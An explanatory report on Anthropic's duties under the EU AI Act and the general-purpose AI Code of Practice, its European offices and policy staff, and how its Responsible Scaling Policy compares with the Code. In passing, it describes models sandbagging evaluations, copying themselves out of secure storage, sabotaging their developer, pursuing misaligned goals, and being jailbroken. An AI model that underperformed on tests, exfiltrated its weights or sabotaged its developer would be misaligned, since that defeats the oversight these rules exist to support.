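# Anthropic, the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

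## What does EU law require of Anthropic, and what is the Code of Practice?

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. Because it sells them in the European Union, it is subject to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. Much of the Act covers AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or policing, but a separate part covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Makers of these models can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document, to show that they comply with that part. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the Code on 10 July 2025. Anthropic said later that month that it would sign, and the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists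 it as a signatory. By early December 2026, journalists were reporting that the Commission was preparing a formal case against the company.

The supervisor is the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Its remit grew in July 2026. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the office now has exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For Anthropic, that should mean one supervisor for both the Claude apps and the models they run on.

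### The duties in the Act

*Article 2* of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, applies the law to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are based inside or outside the Union. "Placing on the market" means first making the model available there. Anthropic would therefore have had the same duties even with no employees in Europe.

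*Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, sets four duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model, using the AI Office's template. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

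Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can be classified as posing this risk. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", as measured by technical tools and benchmarks, or the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps.

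Training compute is a crude stand-in for danger, and the experts who drafted the safety part of the Code were unhappy with it. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would face the extra duties, but that estimates suggested hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold or give companies a quick way to contest the presumption. The threshold was still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026. The statement lists Claude 4 Opus, alongside models from OpenAI and Google, as an example of what the extra duties are for, so Anthropic is not a borderline case.

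The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which reproduces Article 55, lists those extra duties briefly. The provider must evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code adds details that Article 55 leaves out, such as how many days a provider has to report a cyberattack and how capable a thief its security must be able to stop.

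### Who wrote the Code

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code over about nine months. The Commission appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and around 1,000 participants commented on successive drafts. Nine of the experts put their names to the Safety and Security chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

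In April 2025, while the Code was still in draft, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, alleged that model providers had privileged access to the drafters. They said providers met the chairs in dedicated workshops, while most other participants had much more limited access. The complaint concerned providers as a group, including Anthropic. The Commission had announced the workshops at the start of the process, saying that providers were the Code's main addressees. It describes the Code as the work of independent experts in a "multi-stakeholder process", and the chairs say they took in feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. These statements do not contradict the two groups' account of the workshops. It is harder to establish whether the extra access changed the text, and records of meetings are not enough to show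 this. The final chapter includes provisions that companies could be expected to dislike, such as outside testing and unredacted reports to the regulator, but it also lets each company set its own thresholds for acceptable risk.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter consists mostly of the Model Documentation Form, on which a provider records the information that Article 53 requires. The Copyright chapter turns the duty to have a copyright policy into specific practices, such as obeying machine-readable opt-outs when crawling the web and giving rightsholders a way to complain. Both chapters are open to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk and is by far the most demanding.

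### One model's path through the Safety and Security chapter

If Anthropic is training a new Claude model that will be its most capable yet, it first needs a Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a signatory sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is an older document of the same general kind. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the Framework to define tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would call for, and estimate when the company expects to have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. The company must approve the Framework internally at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval. It must then review the Framework,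 including any failures to follow it, at least every 12 months.

While training goes on, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen in advance, for example after a given amount of compute. Before release comes a full assessment. The company has to look for systemic risks of any kind, but four are compulsory for every signatory:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
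- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each risk, the company gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could happen, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, with as much skill as the people who might misuse it, and must guard against "sandbagging", where a model underperforms because it has detected a test. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already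 been through the process, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified.

A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks "acceptable", after allowing a safety margin for whatever its tests may have missed. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model. The weak point is that the company defines the tiers, runs most of the tests and judges the result. The chapter does require tiers to be measurable, to rest on the model's capabilities, and to include at least one that the model has not reached. But it sets no common threshold for all signatories, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both comply with the Code.

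The company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would stop holding. The report includes the evaluation results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, any available reports by outside evaluators, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. A company that the AI Office regards as acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version first. The company normally has to update the reports on its most capable models every six months, and sooner if something, including a near miss, undermines the original justification. It has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic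 risk.

The Code also requires security measures, because a stolen model carries none of its owner's safeguards. The company must specify which attackers it intends to withstand. At a minimum, these include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. They also include insiders, who are defined to include AI models as well as staff, so the company must also isolate models to prevent them from copying themselves out.

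After release the company monitors how people use the model and gives independent researchers free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model is involved in a serious incident, deadlines apply for a first report to the AI Office:

| What the model's involvement led to | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
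| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model's escape from secure storage | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects a causal link. It must then provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

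### What signing changes

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 bind Anthropic whether or not it signs the Code, but signing changes how it proves that it meets them. A signatory can prove this by following the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as adequate. A company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright some other way.

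Signing the Code also makes the European Commission's demands easier to predict, because the Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Act presumes conformity only for companies that follow a European harmonised standard, a formal technical standard that will eventually replace the Code. Breaching the Code is not itself an offence, because the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act or obstructing its inquiries. In practice, however, there may be little difference between breaching the Code and breaking the Act, because a signatory has told the regulator in detail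 how it means to comply, and a missed five-day deadline under the Code is much easier to prove than "undue delay" under the Act.

### Dates, powers and fines

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission is clear that providers had to comply from that date, although it could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Its enforcement powers include demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under *Article 111* (activeMind.legal), models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to Claude 4 Opus, but not to any model Anthropic has first released in the EU since 2 August 2025.

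The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies to large AI companies, because it exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's substantive rules, ignores a request for information, answers one with incorrect or misleading material, or refuses access to a model. The provider can see the preliminary findings and respond before any decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

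How effective these powers are depends partly on staffing. The chairs of the safety chapter backed a call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, and warned in July 2025 that nobody there was assigned to monitor frontier AI development.

### The research exemption

Article 2 excludes some research and development from the Act. Paragraph 6 excludes models that a developer creates and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Paragraph 8, which matters more to a commercial lab, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service. A recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute confirms that this includes research aimed at a product. The paragraph 8 exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions".

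The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer is still using for research or prototyping before they reach the market. This exemption fits awkwardly with Article 55, which requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development, and with the Code, whose signatories promise to assess risks before release as well as after it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also cover models kept in-house if the company uses them in internal processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. It is now disputed how the exemption applies when an unreleased model under test reaches the open internet and acts on somebody else's systems.

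## When did Anthropic arrive in Europe, and who speaks for it there?

Anthropic had no office in the EU while lawmakers negotiated the AI Act. It opened a small office in London in 2023, and in March 2024 it announced its first EU office, in Dublin, three months after negotiators agreed on the substance of the law. It has since expanded quickly in Europe, mostly to sell Claude. Its policy staff there are harder to identify. In July 2026, members of the European Parliament (MEPs) complained when Anthropic sent a technical employee to a hearing in place of its head of public policy.

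### Offices and jobs

| Date | Anthropic in Europe | The AI Act and the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Opens a small London office | Negotiators reach a political agreement in December |
| 2024 | Announces the Dublin office in March; launches Claude in Europe during the year | The Act enters into force on 1 August |
| Early 2025 | Opens a research office in Zurich; appoints a regional head in April | Experts are drafting the Code |
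| November 2025 | Announces offices in Paris and Munich | Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August |
| March 2026 | Announces 200 more jobs in Dublin | |
| May 2026 | Announces an office in Milan | Enforcement is due to begin on 2 August |

According to RTÉ's *AI startup Anthropic to open Dublin office*, a spokesperson said of the Dublin plan, "We hope to have Ireland as our main establishment." Under EU data protection law, the regulator in the country of a company's main establishment takes the lead in supervising it. The choice matters less under the AI Act, because the AI Office supervises Anthropic wherever it is based. The Irish Times' *AI company Anthropic to open office in Dublin* reported that Anthropic planned to start with legal, sales and personnel staff, and wanted only a small presence in Ireland by the end of 2024.

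In April 2025, Anthropic announced larger hiring plans, with more than 100 new jobs in Europe, mainly in Dublin and London, according to Reuters' *AI firm Anthropic announces 100 roles in Europe, new EMEA head* (2025). EMEA stands for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which the company treats as one region. The jobs were in sales, engineering, research and business operations. Earlier that year, Anthropic had opened its Zurich office, a small research group under the AI scientist Neil Houlsby.

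When Anthropic (2025) announced the Paris and Munich offices that November, it said it had tripled its EMEA staff in a year and that run-rate revenue there, meaning current sales projected over a full year, had grown more than ninefold. It gave no absolute figures for either, so both may have grown from a small base.

According to *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland to meet strong enterprise demand* (2026), published by IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investment, the company planned to add 200 jobs in Dublin by 2027 and move to an office of 21,000 square feet. The new office was six times the size of the existing one, which implies that Anthropic's hoped-for main establishment had occupied about 3,500 square feet. The new jobs were in engineering, sales, finance, legal and compliance, and operations. Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, called the plan "a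 strong vote of confidence" and said he looked forward to developing the government's partnership with Anthropic. The company thus had a friendly government in Ireland, which was due to hold the presidency of the Council of the EU later that year.

Anthropic (2026) described Milan as its sixth European office, alongside London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich. London and Zurich are outside the EU. The list does not include Brussels, where the Commission and the AI Office are based, although Anthropic has advertised for a policy employee there.

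### Was Anthropic late?

Anthropic had no EU office from which to lobby on the original text of the Act, though it may still have influenced the text from abroad. Its Dublin office was open by April 2025, while the experts were still drafting the Code. Arriving late may have been less of a disadvantage than it appears, because much of the detail on safety duties is in the Code.

Anthropic arrived in Europe later than Google, Microsoft and Meta, which had large businesses there long before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. Mistral, a French company, started in the EU. OpenAI is a closer comparison because it is also an American AI developer that set up in Europe only recently. It had already chosen Dublin when Anthropic announced its own office there. In October 2025, Stieffatre's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* grouped OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral as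 AI companies that had recently arrived in Brussels.

The established companies also have far larger lobbying operations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which had complained about providers' access to the Code's drafters, added up the lobbying spending that digital companies declared in the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of lobbyists. Meta was spending €10 million a year, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. Stieffatre's report on the study gives no separate figure for Anthropic, OpenAI or Mistral.

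The digital industry's annual spending on lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. The increase after 2023 was more than twice that of the previous two years. These totals cover everything from consumer law to telecommunications, so they don't show how much companies spent on the AI Act. Lobbying on digital rules continued after negotiators agreed on the Act, and a company that arrived in 2024 still had plenty to lobby about. By October 2025, companies were campaigning for a pause in applying the Act.

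### Commercial posts and policy posts

Most of the European leaders Anthropic has named run sales. In April 2025 Anthropic made Guillaume Princen its head of EMEA. He had been the payments company Stripe's first employee outside the United States and had built up its European business. By November he covered only startups, mid-sized companies and digital businesses, while two new hires ran sales by region, Pip White in northern Europe from London and Thomas Remy in southern Europe from Paris. Remy, who had spent 11 years at Google Cloud, also leads the Milan team. Chris Ciauri, whom Anthropic hired in 2025 as Managing Director of International, also has a commercial job.

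Steve Jarrett, formerly chief AI officer of the French telecoms group Orange, was due to join Anthropic in Paris on 25 August 2026. He did not disclose his title, but said he would at first help the company to "better understand and adapt" its products to European and African needs, according to Reuters' *Anthropic hires Orange's AI chief amid Europe push* (2026). That sounds like a product role, and his description does not mention representing the company to regulators.

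Anthropic listed "policy collaboration" among the purposes of its Paris and Munich offices, but it did not name a head of policy for Brussels or for Europe as a whole in its announcements of those offices or the Milan office. Two undated job advertisements give a better idea of what its policy staff do.

Anthropic advertised for an EU policy analyst in *External Affairs, Brussels*, asking for at least five years' experience of EU digital policy. The analyst would help the company deal with the Commission, Parliament, think tanks and academics, analyse legislative proposals, draft responses to public consultations, and organise briefings and events. Anthropic wanted someone with a record of "effective and creative advocacy" who enjoyed running campaigns that affect legislation. Much of this work is lobbying, though Anthropic calls it external affairs.

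The Paris job, *External Affairs, France*, was more senior. Anthropic asked for at least ten years' experience and offered a salary of €215,000 to €255,000. The successful candidate would be the French government's day-to-day contact, cover southern Europe and support work in Africa. They would also build a coalition of government agencies, nonprofits, safety institutes and academics to share knowledge about AI policy. Both advertisements mention a wider EMEA policy team, which may include more senior people in Brussels, so they don't show that Anthropic cares more about Paris than Brussels. According to the Paris advertisement, the international policy team works from the United States.

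Both jobs combine policy with sales. Anthropic expected the Brussels analyst to support commercial efforts "as appropriate", and it expected the Paris lead to work closely with the team that sells Claude to governments. The Paris lead would therefore have a part in selling Claude to the same French officials with whom they discussed regulating AI developers.

### The hearing of 14 July 2026

The Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection first sought to question Anthropic at a debate on 6 May about the cybersecurity risks of models such as Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). MEPs from the liberal Renew Europe group and from The Left expressed regret at the refusal (Agence Europe, *MEPs warn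 that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*).

OpenAI took the opportunity to look more cooperative. Within days George Osborne, a former British finance minister who was leading its talks with the Commission, wrote to offer access to a new OpenAI model with similar abilities. Anthropic's senior people did have some part in European public life that month. Its co-founder Chris Olah was invited to speak at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, which the company mentioned when it announced the Milan office.

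The committee asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, for the July hearing. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that the company instead sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Greenberg had joined only in April and described himself as a technical expert rather than a policy specialist.

The choice made some sense. The committee had invited the company to discuss the safety and security implications of Mythos, which a technical employee might explain better than a policy executive. The invitation is described in *Anthropic’s EU Hearing Exposes a New AI Risk*, a blog post by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance. But a month earlier, US export controls had temporarily cut foreign users off from Anthropic's most capable models, and MEPs also wanted to know how far Europe could rely on an American supplier.

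Dirk Gotink, a Dutch MEP, said the American decision showed that the transatlantic partnership might not be as solid as Europeans had expected. He acknowledged that the United States was leading in AI and the EU was trying to catch up. Greenberg told the committee that the past month had made the company "acutely aware" of the geopolitical complexity its technology was creating. He said Anthropic would keep working with the US government on a lasting framework that gave customers and governments around the world some predictability. He also welcomed Anthropic's "constructive conversations" with the AI Office, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

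Kim van Sparrentak, also a Dutch MEP, asked what Anthropic was doing to keep people and businesses safe in Europe as well as in the United States. She wanted to know how the company would keep the model out of the wrong hands and prevent anyone from using it as a weapon "for geopolitical gain".

Greenberg cited Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic works with selected organisations to find and fix weaknesses in their software. He said it had expanded to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and that participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month. He warned that competitors would probably have models with similar abilities within months, and called for AI developers, software companies, security researchers, open-source maintainers and governments to prepare together.

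The figures suggest that the project was useful to its members, but they are only a partial answer to van Sparrentak's question. In White's account, Greenberg did not say how many of the organisations were European, or what Anthropic would do for European customers if the US government ordered another suspension. There may be no good answer to the second question, since an American company has to obey American export controls, but someone in charge of Anthropic's government relations would have been better placed to say so.

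Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, focused more on what the EU could do for itself. She told MEPs that the Commission's new action plan on cybersecurity and AI contained a blueprint for organising access to advanced models, including choosing trusted users. She said the issue was technological sovereignty and security as well as competition.

Afterwards van Sparrentak told Politico, "It's clear from this hearing Anthropic doesn't care about Europe." According to SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation*, a summary of Politico's reporting, MEPs also worried that Greenberg could not answer policy questions, and some wondered whether AI had written his replies because he appeared to be reading them out. That suspicion is not evidence that he used AI, and witnesses often read from prepared notes.

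Anthropic responded that it was working with the AI Office and ENISA to strengthen cyber resilience, and acknowledged that people could use AI for both defence and attack. The response, as SC Media reports it, did not explain Heck's absence. Van Sparrentak's conclusion is too sweeping, given that Anthropic was hiring hundreds of people in Europe and already talking to regulators there. Her frustration is easier to defend, because the committee had asked for a particular executive after an earlier refusal, and Anthropic had sent a recent recruit from another part of the company.

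### New leadership for government relations

On 4 August 2026, three weeks after the hearing, Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer, responsible for policy and government relationships worldwide. He is a former justice of the California Supreme Court and had recently stepped down as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institution. Since January he had been a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, and he left it to take the job.

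The reporting suggests that Cuéllar's appointment had more to do with Washington than with the MEPs or the AI Office's new enforcement powers, which had taken effect two days earlier. Dastin reports in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that Cuéllar works in San Francisco, answers to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, and has the task of finding common ground with the Trump administration. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic's technology earlier in the year, and the company was challenging that decision in court.

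Anthropic has also moved its former general counsel into a role coordinating with governments outside the United States, according to Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel*. The most important appointment for Europe is probably that of Matt Clifford, a British entrepreneur who advised two prime ministers on AI and designed the UK government's AI action plan. He joined around the start of September to lead Anthropic's work with governments outside North America. An MP alleged a "clear conflict of interest" because Clifford decided to remain chair of ARIA, a British research funding agency, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*.

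On Mastodon, Penfrat (2026) quoted a report that Clifford works in London and answers to Cuéllar, and mocked the appointment as a "beautiful revolving door". Clifford is Managing Director, International Affairs, and handles government relations, while Ciauri, who has almost the same title, handles sales. Clifford's government experience is British, and he has taken charge of relations with the EU institutions from outside the Union.

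## Why did Anthropic sign the Code, and how did its reasons differ from other labs'?

Anthropic said in July 2025 that it would sign because the Code matched its values and built on a safety policy it already had. OpenAI, Google and xAI also agreed to sign all or part of the Code, but each complained about European regulation as it did so. Meta refused to sign. Anthropic did not object to any part of the Code, but it mostly praised the parts that resembled its existing practice.

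### What Anthropic had said about regulation

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy partly with regulators in mind. In the version in force when it agreed to sign the Code, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company said it hoped that other developers would treat the policy as a prototype and that it might "inform regulators about possible best practices". The policy mentions European regulation once, in a list of influences on its design, and does not discuss duties under the AI Act.

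The US government was the only one the company promised to involve. It said it would notify a US agency if a model needed more than its basic safeguards. It also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, in which case it would press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic had also called for transparency rules that would make frontier AI developers document how they identify, assess and reduce risks. In its July statement, Anthropic referred back to that position and presented the Code as the baseline it had wanted. But the Code also bars signatories from releasing a model whose systemic risks they find unacceptable. A documentation rule alone would let a company make a reckless decision as long as it documented the decision honestly.

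### The statement of 21 July 2025

PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site, dates Anthropic's announcement to 21 July, 11 days after the Commission published the Code. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (2025) noted that the Code still needed formal approval. OpenAI had made its commitment conditional on that approval, but Anthropic did not.

Anthropic began by saying that the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability, values it said it had long championed. This claim is hard to test and does not set the company apart. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, published ten days earlier, lists the same three principles and also claims that the company has always followed them.

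The claim about the RSP has more substance. Anthropic wrote that the Code's Safety and Security Frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". That could mean that the drafters borrowed from the RSP, or only that Anthropic would adapt the RSP to comply. The Code and the RSP both tie safeguards to capability levels that the company defines in advance, and the RSP is older. But OpenAI published a similar policy, its Preparedness Framework, in the same year as the first RSP, and said its safety work had been "instrumental" in informing the Code. The drafters probably drew on both policies, though neither company said which provisions came from its own.

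Anthropic also argued that Europe needs "public visibility into AI safety and transparency practices". The Code provides little of this, since most of the reports it requires go only to the AI Office.

Anthropic named only one of the four risks that the Code requires companies to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code does not rank this risk above the other three. Anthropic's emphasis reflects its own policy, which had its most detailed thresholds for these weapons.

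The company spent longer arguing for flexibility. It said that AI changes quickly, different risks need different methods, and the industry is still working out how to assess the risks in the Code. It gave a "critical role" to the Frontier Model Forum, which it called a third-party organisation that bridges industry and government. The Forum is an industry body, and Anthropic had described it in the RSP as a channel for "conversations with other industry actors".

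The Forum could have real influence because the Code's glossary (reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*) defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best. Companies that agree on methods through the Forum therefore help set the standard that applies to them. The drafters limited this influence by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods, defined as going beyond best practice, for much of the work.

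Anthropic's economic case for the Code rested on a forecast that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* includes a similar figure, €1.4 trillion a year by 2034, but Google used it to warn that the Act and the Code might slow AI down. Anthropic said the Code "demonstrates" that flexible safety standards can preserve innovation, but the Code was 11 days old and its effects were still unknown. Anthropic's examples of benefits in Europe, such as drug research at Novo Nordisk and public access to the European Parliament's archives, were already under way.

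Anthropic did not mention copyright in its statement, although it signed all three chapters of the Code, including the one on copyright. Google and xAI both objected to the copyright rules. Anthropic may have had no complaint, or it may have preferred to keep the subject out of a statement about safety. It also did not mention the Code's requirements for independent testing or its deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which would be new burdens even for a company with an established safety policy.

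### How close was the RSP to the Code?

In July 2025 the RSP had firm thresholds for one of the four compulsory risks and for part of another.

| Compulsory risk in the Code | Treatment in the RSP then in force |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Two thresholds: significant help to people with basic technical training, and substantial help to state weapons programmes |
| Loss of control | Partly covered by two thresholds for automating AI research; past either one, the company expected to have to show that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals |
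| Cyber offence | Under "ongoing assessment", with no threshold or required safeguards; testing could happen after release |
| Harmful manipulation | Left out of the commitments, because Anthropic considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" |

Anthropic had said it did not yet know enough to set risk tiers for cyber offence and manipulation. Signing the Code committed it to setting them, because signatories must define measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. They may use other criteria only for additional risks they identify themselves. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* counts the compulsory list among the Code's advances on existing practice.

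The RSP also required fewer full assessments than the Code. A new model needed one only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed, or if the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, ordered one. Anthropic defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements. The Code requires a full assessment before any model with systemic risk goes on the market, though the company can reuse earlier work that still applies.

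This difference became relevant soon after Anthropic signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company safety policies with the Code, reports that Anthropic decided Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" and relied on automated tests and comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic made that decision under the RSP and may have done further work to comply with the Code.

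Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to release. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but the policy did not mention a veto for either body. OpenAI's policy was stricter on this point because a board committee could reverse management's decisions. The Code also leaves the decision to the company. A company can meet the Code's governance requirements by, for example, assigning risk monitoring to a senior executive who isn't responsible for research or products. The RSP did not require the Responsible Scaling Officer to be independent in that way.

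The Code made a bigger difference to what outsiders could see. Under the RSP, Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its assessments. It also planned to have an outside reviewer check about once a year whether it had followed its procedures, though not whether its conclusions were right. It made no promise to inform any European authority. As a signatory to the Code, it must send the AI Office the full documents, except for any redactions to a Model Report that national security law requires.

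The Code has no equivalent of the RSP's clause about lowering safeguards when a competitor is less careful. A signatory could try to include similar reasoning in its criteria for acceptable risk, but it would have to justify those criteria to the AI Office.

### Anthropic's example of flexibility

To show why rules should be adaptable, Anthropic cited its latest change to the RSP, which concerned a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It first applied them when it released Claude Opus 4, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Some of the safeguards make the model harder to misuse, and others protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

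The change narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model. In the July statement, the company said the change had "clarified which actors are in-scope." Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders that the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights.

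Critics in the AI safety community suspected that Anthropic could not meet its earlier standard, because the change took effect about a week before it released Opus 4. They also pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees had the relevant access. If many did, the exclusion could weaken protection against criminal gangs too, since hackers often get in by taking over an insider's account. The critics acknowledged that most other developers had worse security commitments.

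Anthropic describes the change on its policy page as a "minor revision". It had given its reasons in the policy's changelog before the criticism appeared. For weapons, it worried that many people would gain access to an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards on any subject, than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. For models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it was more worried about the AI sabotaging the company from within.

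The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable. The argument about AI research is weaker, because a model that could do a researcher's job would be well worth stealing, and the thief could run it without safeguards. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove that Anthropic had breached the earlier standard.

This was also an odd example to use in praise of the Code, which requires signatories to guard against insiders, including senior managers and researchers. A company that only met the revised ASL-3 standard would appear to fall short of the Code. Anthropic can still revise its rules as a signatory, but it must record how and why it changed its Framework and send the new version to the AI Office.

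An earlier change shows both the case for flexibility and the problem with it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter cycle had pushed staff to test often when they could have been improving the tests. That may have been the right decision, but nobody outside the company had to agree to it.

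### What the other labs said

The French company Mistral committed to the Code first and OpenAI second, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A week later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft would likely sign, according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes Meta's refusal that day, and The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes xAI's statement. The European Commission now lists Mistral, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google as full signatories.

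| Company | Date in July 2025 | Decision | Stated reason | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | By 11 July | Sign | – | Had sought a delay to the Act |
| OpenAI | 11 July | Sign, if the AI Board approved the Code | "our commitment to providing capable, accessible, and secure AI models for Europeans" | "Too often in Europe, the limelight has been taken by regulation" |
| Microsoft | 18 July | "likely we will sign" | Wanted "to find a way to be supportive" | None yet: "We need to read the documents" |
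| Meta | 18 July | Refuse | – | "legal uncertainties" and measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" |
| Anthropic | 21 July | Sign | The Code advances "transparency, safety and accountability" | None |
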